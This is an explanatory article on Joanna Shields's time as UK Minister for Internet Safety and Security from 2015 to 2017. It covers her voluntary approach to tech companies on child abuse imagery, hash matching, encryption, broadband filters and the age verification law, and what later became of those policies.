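# Joanna Shields as UK Minister for Internet Safety and Security, 2015 to 2017

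## What posts did Joanna Shields hold, and what was she responsible for?

Joanna Shields, Baroness Shields, is an American-British technology executive and Conservative member of the House of Lords. She was the United Kingdom's first Minister for Internet Safety and Security, from May 2015 to June 2017. The UK then had no general law on the safety of online services, and ministers relied largely on agreements with internet companies. In October 2017 the government published the Internet Safety Strategy green paper, a consultation that began a move towards regulation and eventually led to the Online Safety Act 2023. Another minister led the work on that paper because of when Shields held her posts.

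Before her government roles, Shields worked at Google, ran the social network Bebo and was Facebook's managing director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In October 2012 the government chose her to head a body that promoted London's technology companies and sought investment for them, as Number 10's *Joanna Shields to lead Tech City Investment Organisation* records. She stepped down as its chief executive in January 2014 but stayed on as chair. That summer she also became an unpaid adviser on the digital economy to the Prime Minister, David Cameron. The role involved occasional advice on digital industries and entrepreneurship, according to Tech City News' *Joanna Shields becomes PM's Digital Economy Adviser* (2014). She entered the Lords as a life peer on 16 September 2014. Most of this public work concerned business growth. Her background in safety policy came from a UK-US taskforce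 against online child sexual abuse, which she had led for two years when she was appointed minister, as Silicon UK's *Government Appoints Joanna Shields As Internet Security Minister* reported.

### The posts in order

UK Parliament's *Baroness Shields* gives the exact dates of her two ministerial posts, and the rest of the table comes from government announcements. All the posts in the table were unpaid.

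| Date | Post | Department |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2015 | Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Internet Safety and Security | DCMS, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport |
| 3 December 2015 | The same title, now as a joint minister | DCMS and the Home Office, the interior ministry |
| December 2016 | The same title, and Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Crime and Harms | Home Office only |
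| 15 June 2017 | End of ministerial office | None |
| 11 September 2017 to February 2018 | Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Safety | Cabinet Office (not a ministerial post) |

"Minister for Internet Safety and Security" was the everyday form of the longer title in the first row. The government announced her departure from DCMS on 16 December 2016, and her post there ended on 21 December, according to Parliament's record.

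Some online biographies give a different chronology. One version dates her appointment as Minister for Internet Safety and Security to December 2016 and lists a single Special Representative post from that month to February 2018. The government's biography, *Baroness Shields OBE*, dates the ministerial title from May 2015 and lists the post that ended in February 2018 as a separate one, which had a different name and began in September 2017. The same online version also has her joining the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport in 2015, although the department added "Digital" to its name only in 2017.

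Shields held no ministerial office between 15 June and 11 September 2017. Whether she remained Special Representative on Internet Crime and Harms in those months is unclear, because the government announced the start of that role but no end date. FutureScot's *Special representative on internet safety appointed by Prime Minister* described the September role as "newly created", and the change of name and department also suggests a new appointment. She probably stayed on the board of WePROTECT, the international alliance against online child sexual exploitation, throughout the gap, since the September list of duties had her "continue serving" on it.

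### Remit and powers

The government set out three responsibilities for Shields in *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State for Internet Safety and Security*. She was to work to have terrorist, radicalising and extremist content removed from the internet, and to make the internet safer for children by curbing abuse, exploitation, bullying and access to harmful content. She was also to promote "safe, open access to the internet for everyone". The last duty can conflict with the other two, because a measure that keeps harmful pages from children may also block lawful and useful ones.

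A parliamentary under-secretary is the lowest rank of minister with a policy brief in a department, below ministers of state and the secretary of state, who heads the department. According to the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*, junior ministers exercise only the responsibilities their secretary of state delegates. They answer questions in Parliament, steer bills through it, handle correspondence and maintain relations with outside organisations. The secretary of state approves the key decisions and is ultimately accountable. Descriptive titles such as "Minister for Internet Safety and Security" are courtesy titles, a practice that dates from the 1970s, and confer no powers.

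Shields could therefore negotiate with companies, chair meetings and prepare proposals for legislation. She could not commit the government to a law on her own authority, and her title gave her no power to order a company to change its service. Collective responsibility also required her to support the government's agreed position in public or resign, so her statements in office on whether to regulate the internet are mainly evidence of government policy and only partly of her private opinion.

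Being unpaid did not lower her rank. The law caps the number of paid ministers at 109, so a government must appoint any others without pay.

### Two departments, several ministers

At first Shields answered only to the Culture Secretary. Seven months later Cameron also appointed her to the Home Office because her remit already covered some of its policy, according to *Ministerial appointment* (2015). The Department for Culture, Media and Sport led on domestic online safety, including relations with the internet industry and the plan for age verification, a check that users are at least 18 before a site shows them pornography. The Home Office led on child sexual exploitation, terrorism and other serious crime online.

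Former joint ministers disagree about how well such arrangements work. Jo Swinson, who held an equalities brief across two departments, told the Institute for Government that working this way helped in "preventing the silo mentality". Damian Green, who served in the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice at the same time, recalled having to work for "two bosses who may well have two different agendas".

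Shields shared responsibility for internet safety with other ministers, even inside the Home Office. The minutes of the 18 October 2016 board meeting of UKCCIS, the government's forum on child internet safety, list three ministers as present (UKCCIS, 2016). Sarah Newton, also a junior Home Office minister, told the board that her portfolio covered child sexual exploitation and counter-extremism, which were also in Shields's remit. Edward Timpson came from the Department for Education, which issued the safeguarding guidance for schools. Six weeks later, Shields and Timpson gave evidence on children and the internet to the House of Lords Communications Committee alongside a health minister, Nicola Blackwood (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2016). A policy on online harm from these years may therefore have come from any of four departments, and Shields's title alone is weak evidence that she was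 behind it.

### UKCCIS and the voluntary approach

The UK Council for Child Internet Safety (UKCCIS) was the main domestic body through which Shields dealt with companies. Founded in 2008, it had more than 200 member organisations from government, industry, law, academia and charities, and was directed by an executive board of about 29. UKCCIS's *Mission Statement and Board Terms of Reference* (2016) gave 11 seats to industry and four to parents' and children's charities. Most of the others went to public bodies, including the police, the communications regulator Ofcom and the three ministers who shared the chair, one each from DCMS, the Home Office and the Department for Education. The board met quarterly and took no formal votes, and the ministers decided when members could not agree.

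Those terms of reference list self-regulation among both the council's activities and its values. Under this voluntary approach, companies follow agreements and guidance without a legal duty to do so. Members undertook to follow the policies that the board adopted, but the council could not fine a company that ignored them, and companies could choose not to join.

The approach was most effective with family-friendly filters, which are network filters that let parents block categories of content. The large internet providers agreed to make every home broadband customer choose whether to switch them on. At a UKCCIS meeting chaired by Shields in June 2016, the head of its filtering group reported that members had also dealt with overblocking, the accidental blocking of harmless sites, and proposed closing the group (UKCCIS, 2016).

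Social media was harder to reach in this way, and the council relied on companies to act voluntarily. It wrote a guide urging them to practise "safety by design", which means building protections into a product from the start. Tony Close of Ofcom, whose working group was promoting the guide, told the October 2016 meeting about training events, a session for start-ups and a video.

Board members disagreed about how far self-regulation could go when UKCCIS (2017) discussed the government's planned strategy on 28 March 2017. John Carr, who represented a coalition of children's charities, agreed that self-regulation could work well, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the industry-funded body that finds child sexual abuse images and has them removed. But he doubted that companies would always do the right thing, and he wanted a regulator. He added that few firms outside the largest used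 the available tools against abuse images, and that the tools should be compulsory. Nick Pickles of Twitter warned that high mandatory standards in general might shut smaller companies out of the UK market. Adam Kinsley of the broadcaster and internet provider Sky thought that providers had done what ministers asked of them on filters, but complained that nobody oversaw the sector as a whole. Several members backed his call for a figure like an ombudsman, independent of government.

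### The handover of December 2016

By the time of that discussion Shields had left the board. Theresa May had kept her in the joint role on becoming Prime Minister in July 2016, but five months later Shields became the Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Crime. The government explained in *Baroness Shields appointed as the PM's Special Representative on Internet Crime* (2016) that she would be "relinquishing her domestically-focused role" and would work with global technology companies and other governments. She kept the leadership of WePROTECT and her Home Office projects on extremist content, including one on how terrorist propaganda moves across networks. The government credited her with leading the development of the age verification proposals at DCMS and described that work as finished.

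The announcement did not name anyone to take over the domestic brief. *Government launches major new drive on internet safety*, published on 27 February 2017, stated in its notes that Tracey Crouch, a DCMS minister already responsible for sport, tourism and heritage, had taken on domestic online safety "as part of the move". Crouch chaired the UKCCIS board in March and introduced herself as the DCMS minister responsible for child internet safety. The minutes list Newton as the Home Office minister on the board, absent that day, and do not list Shields among the attendees or the apologies.

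The main news of 27 February was the Internet Safety Strategy, which Karen Bradley, the Culture Secretary, was leading across government on the Prime Minister's behalf. She expected to publish a green paper that summer. Bradley already knew the field, because she had sat on the UKCCIS board with Shields in 2015 as a junior Home Office minister. Her promotion in July 2016 had made her one of Shields's two superiors.

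The government published a green paper, which meant that it had not yet settled its policy. According to UK Parliament's *What is a Draft bill?*, green papers usually put forward ideas for public discussion, while white papers state more definite intentions. The terms have no formal definition, and neither changes the law, because that requires a bill.

Ministers began work on the strategy in February 2017, about ten weeks after Shields gave up the domestic brief. She may still have contributed to it, because the government planned round tables with ministers and officials from several departments, including the Home Office, where she remained a minister until June. But the announcement mentions her only in its notes, and only for her international role. The department she had left in December 2016 published the green paper in October 2017, four months after she ceased to be a minister.

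By then she held her second post as Special Representative. *Prime Minister's Special Representative on Internet Safety* (2017) lists her tasks as representing the UK at international forums, encouraging companies to develop new safety measures and persuading the large platforms to help smaller ones. She was to support the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary and the Culture Secretary "at home and abroad", a broader remit than her first such role, which had an international focus. The Lords Communications Committee had called for a children's digital champion, and in a debate on its report that November, Shields told the House that her post was "not exactly the role envisioned by the committee" (*Baroness Shields*, Parallel Parliament, 2017).

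### Whether anyone succeeded her

Nobody took over the ministerial title, and the government's page for the office lists Shields as its only holder. After June 2017 the two halves of her remit remained separate. Matt Hancock, the digital minister at DCMS, was chairing the UKCCIS board by December 2017. UKCCIS's *Executive Board meeting minutes* (2017) record that he set out a plan there to extend the council to users of all ages and rename it the UK Council for Internet Safety. In 2018 his successor, Margot James, chaired the new body jointly with an education minister and Victoria Atkins, the Home Office's Minister for Crime, Safeguarding and Vulnerability.

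Similar titles have been used again, but only for the domestic half of the brief. Crouch's title in the March 2017 minutes is "Minister for Online Safety", when Shields was still in office at the Home Office. Under the Labour government elected in 2024, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch introduced herself to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee as Minister for Online Safety and the Digital Economy.

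## How did she work with internet companies against child sexual abuse?

Shields asked internet companies to devise their own measures against child sexual abuse and saw little need to compel them. "Regulation should be a last resort," she told a London conference in May 2015, in the week of her appointment. She argued that by the time a government has made a law, the problem has often changed. Quartz's *The UK’s new minister for internet security says government should innovate* reported that she would take WePROTECT as her model. Under WePROTECT, ministers had given the companies a problem and left their engineers to work out solutions.

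She had made the same case at WePROTECT's first summit, five months before she became a minister. Shields (2014) complained in *#WeProtect Children Online Global Summit* that in the past officials had arrived with new rules and companies had sent advisers to limit them, so little progress followed. Her argument had some force, because a company, unlike a national parliament, can change its product worldwide. But the method also left each company to decide how much to do and disclose.

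### WePROTECT

WePROTECT began in the summer of 2013, when David Cameron asked internet providers and platforms to put their best engineers to work on online child abuse. That November the UK and the US agreed to set up a joint taskforce, which Shields led. In May 2014 technical staff from 48 companies met to work on the problems of people sharing abuse images and adults approaching children online for sex.

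Shields introduced four results at the London summit that December. IBM, Getty Images and others had designed a facial-recognition tool to help police identify victims faster. Dell and Visa Europe had a system that scored the risk of an online contact and warned the young person. Microsoft was developing a way for young people to report and block sexual images of themselves, and Facebook described its work on finding victims and offenders. Much of this was still at an early stage. According to WeProtect Global Alliance's *2014 WePROTECT Summit, London*, the companies pledged to continue developing the "concepts". Shields cited the facial-recognition and risk-warning tools again in September 2015, but gave no figures for their use.

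The summit brought together more than 50 countries, 26 technology companies and 10 non-governmental organisations. According to the UK government's *Global war declared on online child sexual abuse*, 48 countries and international organisations signed a Statement of Action. They agreed to build a database of abuse images or contribute to an international one, and to set up reporting bodies like the IWF. The UK also announced a new offence of sending a sexual communication to a child. Ministers were thus ready to legislate against offenders but relied on voluntary commitments from companies.

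The Family Online Safety Institute, based in Washington, approved of this approach to industry. Google and Microsoft had changed their search engines in 2013 after Cameron asked them to, and the institute's *#WEPROTECT* concluded that companies did well when a government set them an objective and left the technology to them.

Shields continued these appeals as minister. In September 2015 she asked more than 60 experts at an industry event in London to bring new products to the next summit, in Abu Dhabi that November. In 2016 WePROTECT merged with the Global Alliance against Child Sexual Abuse Online, a group of governments founded in 2012. In November 2016 Shields said that 70 countries belonged to one or the other. The merger explains part of the growth in membership, since the Global Alliance already had 52 member states at the time of the London summit. A few weeks later she told the Lords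 that the alliance had more than 70 "countries and organisations", a figure that did not count only countries.

At Abu Dhabi the participating governments agreed to adopt the Model National Response, a list of what a country needs to deal with online child sexual exploitation. It covers policy and governance, law enforcement, care for victims, wider social measures, and work with industry and the media. A government compares its own services with the list, identifies the gaps and decides which to fill first. Shields explained in *Baroness Shields’ speech at INTERPOL Specialists Group meeting*, in November 2016, that the model defines the capabilities but leaves each country to choose how to provide them. She used the speech to launch detailed guidance on each capability.

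At the London summit, the UK had promised £50 million over five years. Shields said in September 2015 that the government had put this sum into a new UNICEF fund, but in her Interpol speech she described two separate commitments. UNICEF received £10 million for work in 17 countries in 2015/16. The other £40 million was to go over four years to the Fund to End Violence Against Children, which Shields launched in New York in July 2016 with the heads of the United Nations and UNICEF. The early results she reported from the programme included 28 prosecutions in Guatemala and support for 2,244 child victims in Kenya. These figures measure activity, not how far online abuse fell in either country.

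Shields can fairly be called one of the founders of WePROTECT, though later biographies call her the founder. In late 2016 she told the Lords that she was proud to belong to the alliance's "founding team, brought together by our Government in 2014", according to Parallel Parliament. The following March she said that the government had founded and funded it. Contemporary accounts fit her account better than the biographies', because Cameron convened the companies and hosted the summit, while Shields led the work with industry.

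### How hash matching works

The most concrete commitment from the London summit was to use hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a known image. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo agreed to block images the IWF had identified, as The Irish Times' *Child sexual abuse searches cut by Google changes* reported at the time.

Suppose police find a photograph of abuse on an offender's computer. They add it to the Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database. An IWF analyst views the photograph, confirms that it is illegal and grades its severity from A, the worst, to C. Software then calculates a hash from the image, and the IWF adds that code to a list, which it supplies to companies that have passed its vetting. Later, someone tries to post a copy on a social network that uses the list. The network's software calculates the file's hash and finds it on the list. The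 company can then block the upload, even if no user has reported it.

MD5 and SHA-1, two standard hashing methods, recognise only exact copies, so they miss a photograph with even a small edit. Lester (2015) reports in *Latest technology combating child sexual abuse images online a “game-changer”* that most IWF members preferred Microsoft's PhotoDNA because it can recognise altered images.

The five companies tested the list in the first months of Shields's term. IWF (2015) announced at the Abu Dhabi summit that it had created just under 19,000 hashes since June, all from category A images in the Home Office database. Each company received a single delivery of hashes to use over seven weeks. The companies had volunteered for the test and each decided for itself what to do with a match, although Shields had said in September that the summit commitments "mandate concrete action". Lester, who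 worked on the project at the IWF, wrote that the companies found images and removed or blocked them from the first day, but the IWF did not say how many. When asked how it measured success, the IWF cited the number of hashes on the list and the number of companies using it.

A hash list covers only images that an analyst has already seen, so a new photograph can circulate until someone finds and grades it. In 2015 the IWF could not yet offer hashes of videos. A live stream has no known file to compare, so companies depend heavily on human moderators to watch and interrupt it. Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, may involve only text, with no image to match. Shields knew of these gaps and, in her September 2015 speech, described offenders who coerced children into making new images and others who streamed abuse to paying customers.

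David Wall, a criminologist at the University of Leeds, noted in The Next Web's *IWF’s efforts to remove images of child sexual abuse from the Web* (2015) that the list also would not affect images that organised groups traded in closed networks outside the large platforms. He still thought the list worthwhile because it kept the images out of public view and drew in companies that had been reluctant to accept responsibility.

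### The eight-fold fall in Google searches

Shields cited Google as evidence for voluntary action in *Securing children's safety in a digital world*, her speech to the September 2015 industry event. She said that changes to Google's search engine had led to an "eight-fold reduction in people searching for this material", but gave neither a source nor a starting date.

The claim goes back to November 2013, when Google and Microsoft announced at Downing Street that they had changed their search engines to keep abuse images out of results. Cameron said 100,000 different searches would now produce clean results, according to the UK government's *Internet safety summit at Downing Street communique*. At the London summit a year later, the UK government reported that Google had seen a five-fold fall in such searches since the changes. The eight-fold figure probably updates the same count from the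 same starting point. If so, it came from Google and means that there was about one such search for every eight before the changes.

An independent study by the researcher Chad Steel found a smaller effect. He estimated that searches for such material fell by 67 per cent and attributed the fall to the blocking by Google and Microsoft, The Independent reported. Steel dated the start of the fall to July 2013, four months before the Downing Street announcement. Cameron launched his campaign on the subject that July, so publicity and fear of detection may have contributed.

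Searches on one engine are a poor measure of access to abuse images, since people can use other search terms or look elsewhere. In January 2016 Shields said that Google and Microsoft had worked to "all but rid the internet" of search pathways to the material, but later evidence contradicts her. In 2020 the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), a public inquiry covering England and Wales, found that people could still reach such images from common search engines in "three clicks". Research for Ofcom, based on more than 20,000 survey responses, found that people still widely used search engines to reach them, according to MLex's *Search engines, porn sites central to CSAM access, UK study finds* (2026).

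Searches for abuse material have also continued on a large scale. *More than 70 million warnings sent* (Carroll, 2026) reports that people who looked for such material on Google, TikTok, ChatGPT and other services received more than 70 million warnings in two years. That total covers far more than Google Search, so it cannot be compared with the eight-fold claim.

### Safety by design

The UKCCIS guide to safety by design was meant for any service with users under 18, from social networks to interactive games. The UK government's *Child Safety Online* (2016) organises the advice under six headings taken from a European industry scheme: content, parental controls, abuse and misuse, child sexual abuse and illegal contact, privacy, and education.

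The guide advised companies to decide before launch what content to allow, give accounts for under-18s more protective settings from the start, put a reporting button next to every type of content and train staff to deal with the most urgent reports first. Companies whose users were under 13 should consider a closed environment in which moderators check posts before children see them. A service could also place a cookie on the device to stop a child who had given too low an age from trying again with a false one.

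The guide said that hosting child sexual abuse images was illegal and told companies to report suspected images to the IWF and illegal contact to the National Crime Agency. But it only suggested that they "consider" PhotoDNA, so a company could follow the guide without scanning for known images.

Many of the guide's examples of good practice came from internet companies, including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Ask.fm. This made the advice realistic, but it also meant the standard was largely what big platforms already did. UKCCIS also appealed to companies' commercial interest, arguing that safety would protect their brands and reassure advertisers. The guide was probably most useful to small firms with no safety team, which could learn how larger companies handled reports.

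### Extremist content and encryption

Shields tried to apply the same method to terrorism. In her Munich speech, *Beyond business*, Shields (2016) asked technology companies to create a body like the IWF for extremist content, build tools to find and remove it, and help community groups publish alternatives to terrorist propaganda. She acknowledged that the two problems differed and that laws varied between countries. FOSI had already objected to this approach after the London summit, arguing that companies should not use their tools for detecting child abuse images to find terrorist material, because that raised disputes about free speech and could weaken the broad agreement on removing abuse images.

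By the spring of 2017 Shields was more critical of the companies. In *Countering online radicalisation and extremism*, she called progress against terrorist and extremist content "too little too late", although a British police unit had had over 120,000 pieces removed in 2016, more than twice the 2015 figure, and the large companies had proposed a shared database of hashes. Supporters of Islamic State had posted more than 100 links to a bomb-making video on 29 platforms within an hour, and half the links still worked a day later. Even so, she doubted that laws and fines alone would succeed and wanted industry to lead.

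Encryption was harder to reconcile with her approach. In the Lords on 27 October 2015, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger asked about the case for strong encryption without "back door" access. Shields replied that the government did not want back doors, which she said threatened the integrity of the internet, and she later confirmed that it did not intend to weaken encryption in forthcoming legislation. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2015) records that in the same exchange she called the spread of end-to-end encryption "alarming" and said it was essential that companies could decrypt messages and hand them to law enforcement "in extremis".

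These positions are compatible for a service that encrypts messages but keeps the keys. When police obtain a warrant, the company can unlock one suspect's messages without adding a new weakness. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the company cannot unlock the messages. To meet Shields's demand, it would have to keep a copy of the keys or build another way in. She could reply that this was no back door, since the company would control the access and the government would hold no key. But a criminal who broke into the company could use the same access, which is the danger that concerns opponents of back doors. Her answers were consistent only because she defined a back door narrowly. A service such as WhatsApp could not satisfy both demands without weakening the protection it gave users.

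Encryption also affects hash matching, because a company cannot compare an image with a list on its servers if it cannot see the image there. The IWF now wants encrypted services to check for known images before a message is encrypted and sent. A company could then block a known image without being able to read messages later, a narrower power than Shields wanted.

### The results for children and companies

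IICSA published *The Internet Investigation Report* in March 2020, three years after Shields left office. It credited companies with real technical advances and said that PhotoDNA had greatly improved the detection of known images. It also praised the kind of collaboration Shields had promoted, such as a two-day event in late 2018 at which engineers from leading companies built a prototype that could flag possible grooming conversations.

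The panel was much less satisfied with what companies did voluntarily. Their responses sometimes appeared "reactive rather than proactive", and some companies seemed to respond more to bad publicity than to the need to protect children. They could not show that they knew how much abuse took place on their services, which made it difficult to judge whether their efforts were adequate. The inquiry recommended that the government require companies to screen for known abuse images before an upload goes through. No industry witness had said that this was technically impossible. The panel also concluded that regulation in general was "now required", and no witness had argued otherwise.

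This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary action alone, though the inquiry was judging the whole industry over many years, not just Shields's policy. Hash matching is the clearest case. The technique worked and the largest companies had adopted it, but five years after the trial IICSA still thought companies had to be compelled to use it before its use would be universal.

The government kept to the voluntary method for a time. In its reply to the inquiry, it explained that the UK and four allied countries had launched Voluntary Principles in March 2020, drawn up in consultation with six technology companies and WePROTECT. According to Guernsey Press (2020), the pledges extended to new images, live streaming and grooming, which hash lists did not cover.

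The IWF's part of the system has grown considerably since 2015, according to its own figures. Hargreaves (2016), in *Responsible technology companies tackle child sexual abuse images*, reported that the IWF identified and helped remove over 68,000 abuse webpages in 2015. IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report* gives 311,610 confirmed reports for 2025. By then, the hash list had grown from under 19,000 hashes to 3.2 million, and the IWF had 228 members. The increase in reports does not necessarily mean that there is more abuse, because the IWF's analysts now search actively for material, which produced 64 per cent of the reports they assessed in 2025. The organisation warns against using its figures to measure global prevalence.

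Voluntary co-operation succeeded in lowering Britain's share of the world's hosted child sexual abuse material, but this happened before Shields became minister. The share fell from 18 per cent in 1996 to under 1 per cent by 2004, and was 0.3 per cent in 2025. Most of the webpages the IWF acted on in 2025 were hosted in European Union countries, and offenders often reposted removed material under new addresses.

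Artificial intelligence has since increased the number of new abuse images that hash lists miss, because offenders can produce images faster and a list cannot match an image until an analyst has found and graded it. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, more than 260 times as many as in 2024. In October 2026 it reported that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

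## When did she resist legislation, and when did she accept it?

Shields regarded regulation as a last resort, but she did not oppose every law on internet safety. In the House of Lords she defended voluntary filters against a bill that would have made them compulsory, while her department prepared a law to make pornography sites check their users' ages. When peers asked in March 2017 for binding guidance for social media, she would not commit the government either way.

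### Compulsory filters

Baroness Howe of Idlicote, a peer with no party affiliation, had brought a series of online safety bills to the Lords. Her 2015 bill would have made every internet provider and mobile operator ask customers whether they wanted adult content, and check that anyone who chose it was at least 18. Foreign pornography sites would have needed a UK licence, and payment firms would have had to stop serving unlicensed ones. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill [HL]* (2015) records that she took this idea from a 2014 law on online gambling.

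The government already had a 2013 filtering agreement with BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media. Shields said these companies covered about 90 per cent of the market. At the bill's committee stage on 11 December 2015, Lord Morrow gave Ofcom's figure of 88 per cent and cited a survey of 14 smaller providers. Only four offered anything close to the large companies' filters, and seven could provide no information about filtering, according to Parallel Parliament (2015).

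Howe and her supporters also objected that, under the agreement, a child could switch off the filter without any age check, and the provider would then email the account holder. In a poll for the charity CARE, 34 per cent of adults said they would not read such an email immediately, and 14 per cent said they were unlikely to read any email from their provider. Howe also doubted that companies would follow voluntary codes. She told the House that BlackBerry had ignored the mobile operators' code until 2010 and Tesco Mobile had ignored it until 2013.

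Shields replied that the voluntary scheme was working and that changes in technology would make detailed statutory duties out of date. She said the providers would correct any faults that peers found. The British Standards Institution was drafting a standard for age checks, which the providers had said they were willing to adopt. She said their engineers would need time to build it in. Lord Harris of Haringey agreed, but saw this as a reason to legislate. He said the work would take just as long under a statute, but "those timetables become much firmer" and companies would have less room for delay.

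Her answer on the small providers was weaker. In July she had said that these companies told customers they had no child safety credentials. But only one of the ten companies without comparable filters had clearly stated that it did not filter. Morrow also asked why the large providers could not rely on a disclaimer too, if one was enough.

Others made better arguments against the bill than Shields did. The Earl of Erroll, who chaired the group drafting the standard, supported Howe's aim but explained that a filter only checks the address a user requests against a list compiled by people, so it lets through unlisted pages and often blocks a whole website because of a few pages. He wanted the law to act on the sites that supply pornography. Horten (2015) warned in *Online Safety Bill 2015* that the bill would leave private companies to run the system and could extend to much more than pornography,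 harming free expression. Private companies already ran the voluntary filters, but the bill would have extended this to every provider.

The bill went no further than committee. Howe introduced another in June 2016.

### Net neutrality

European law then threatened the voluntary scheme. EU net neutrality rules that took effect on 30 April 2016 required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular sites. The rules allowed exceptions for legal obligations, network integrity and temporary congestion. Family-friendly filters block lawful sites, and the four companies had no legal obligation to offer them. The voluntary approach that Shields valued therefore put the scheme at legal risk.

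David Cameron promised in October 2015 to put the agreement into law. On 11 December Shields told peers that "we must legislate to make our filters regime legal", and gave December 2016 as the deadline. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and the Bishop of Bristol complained of confusion, because she had also said in the debate that legislation was unnecessary. Her statements were compatible, because she wanted a law to protect the existing scheme and opposed one that would extend it to every provider.

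A year later, on 1 December 2016, Shields announced that the government had changed its legal view. Its new advice was that filters were lawful as long as customers could turn them off, because the EU regulation protected users' right to content "of their choice". Ofcom, which enforced the regulation in the UK, agreed. The government still planned to amend the Digital Economy Bill, then before Parliament, to provide that companies "may offer" filters and so remove any doubt.

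In the same speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Shields cited Ofcom research showing that two-thirds of parents knew about the filters and about a third used them. Her 90 per cent figure was the share of customers who could have a filter, so it was little guide to how many children had one. Some parents will have decided against filters, but a third did not know they existed, although the large providers were supposed to ask every customer whether they wanted one.

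Howe questioned the new legal view when the Digital Economy Bill reached the Lords later that month. According to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Economy Bill Debate*, she pointed out that in the full sentence "of their choice" comes directly after "use terminal equipment". She took this to mean that customers could choose their own router, for example, and thought it did not apply to network filters. If she was right, filters would be lawful only under the exception for legal obligations, and the amendment would not meet that exception because saying that companies "may" do something does not oblige them to do it. If the government was right, providers did not need the amendment.

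She also asked who would have to be able to turn off the filter on public wi-fi and whether the amendment would cover mobile networks. Ofcom's agreement with the government made action against the filters unlikely, but Shields acknowledged concern that someone might challenge the legal advice. In Howe's view, a compulsory scheme would have been legally safer than a voluntary one.

### A law on age verification

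Shields took a different position on pornography sites. The 2015 Conservative manifesto had promised to require age verification on all of them. That July, she told the Lords that none of the ten most popular in the UK had robust age checks. Most were based abroad. The regulator of on-demand video had found that 23 of the 25 adult sites most visited from the UK let anyone watch hardcore videos immediately and for free.

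The government opened a consultation on age verification for pornography on 16 February 2016. The UK government's *Government Commitment to Protect Children from Online Pornography* described a legal obligation on companies that profit from pornography to ensure that their users are over 18. In her foreword, quoted in SCL's *Age Verification for Pornography Consultation* (2016), Shields compared the internet with shops, which keep explicit magazines on the top shelf. DCMS (2016) published its response in July, the same month the government introduced the Digital Economy Bill. Howe, her opponent on filters, later congratulated Shields in particular on the bill's age-verification provisions.

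Shields explained the enforcement process to the Lords on 1 December 2016. The regulator would be the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which gives films their age ratings. If a video site based abroad sold subscriptions to British users, the BBFC would first establish that the site showed pornography and operated commercially, and then assess whether its age checks were good enough. If they were not, it would notify the site's owner. If the owner did nothing, the BBFC would notify the firms that processed the subscriptions, so that they could withdraw their services. If the site still had no adequate checks, the BBFC could order internet providers to block it.

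The government had added the blocking power only three days earlier. Without it, the process would have done little against a free site with no payments to cut off. Erroll had made this point a year before, when he called payments "a bit of a red herring" because so much pornography was free. Howe thought free sites mostly served to draw in paying customers, which would make cutting off payments more effective.

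The bill became law as the Digital Economy Act 2017. Section 14 contained the duty to keep under-18s out (O'Dell, 2019, *The demise of the UK's current age verification plans for online porn*). The BBFC formally became the regulator in February 2018.

### Why the scheme never took effect

The government first planned to start the checks in April 2018 but repeatedly postponed them, according to Scottish Legal News' *Controversial law on age verification for adult content abandoned*. It then settled on 15 July 2019. Less than a month before that date, the Culture Secretary, Jeremy Wright, apologised to the Commons because officials had missed a required notification. He did not blame the policy itself (Wright, 2019, *2019 Statement on Online Pornography Age Verification*). The Independent reported that the government had failed to inform the EU of its plans and expected a further delay of six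 months.

Wright insisted the policy had not changed. But in October his successor, Nicky Morgan, announced that the government would not bring that part of the Act into force. *2019 Statement on Online Harms* (Morgan, 2019) said the government would pursue the same aim through its wider plans for a duty of care on internet companies.

Open Rights Group's *ORG BBFC DEA Consultation Response* argued that the scheme could not achieve its aim of protecting children. Others feared for users' privacy or expected people to evade the checks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. The government gave none of these objections as its reason for dropping the scheme, and BBFC (2019) maintained that all its systems were ready. The decision also left a gap in the new plans. End Violence Against Women's *Government drops age verification for porn websites*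 (2019) pointed out that the consultation on those plans had excluded children's access to pornography on the assumption that the 2017 Act would deal with it.

### What happened when checks began in 2025

Age checks first became a legal requirement in January 2025, nearly seven years after the original start date. The Online Safety Act 2023 applied them that month to sites that publish their own pornography, and in July 2025 to services on which users post it, including social networks that allow pornography. Ofcom is the regulator, and a site cannot comply simply by asking users to state their age.

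Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) provides the fullest evidence so far. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had age checks, including all of the top ten, and ten more restricted access from the UK. The other 26 still showed pornography to anyone. Smaller sites were much less likely to comply, and the top 100 receive only a little over a fifth of UK visitors to adult sites. The number of top-100 sites with checks had been falling since January, as sites without them gained visitors.

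Traffic to the sites that introduced age checks in July 2025 fell sharply. Pornhub, the best known of them, lost 31 per cent of its unique visitors in a month, according to The Independent, and Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits* discussed a much larger reported fall. Neither figure measures how many children stayed away, because adults who connect through a VPN or move to a site without checks also drop out of the British count.

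Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* is more useful because it tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8 per cent of them visited a pornography site in a month. Half of that group visited at least one site where pornography was openly available, and the rest reached only sites with age checks. A visit could mean only seeing the age check, and 87 per cent of visits lasted under 30 seconds.

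Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub before the checks and 25 sites afterwards. Five children are too few for a general estimate, but their behaviour fits Ofcom's broader finding that checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector. Many children found the sites through search engines.

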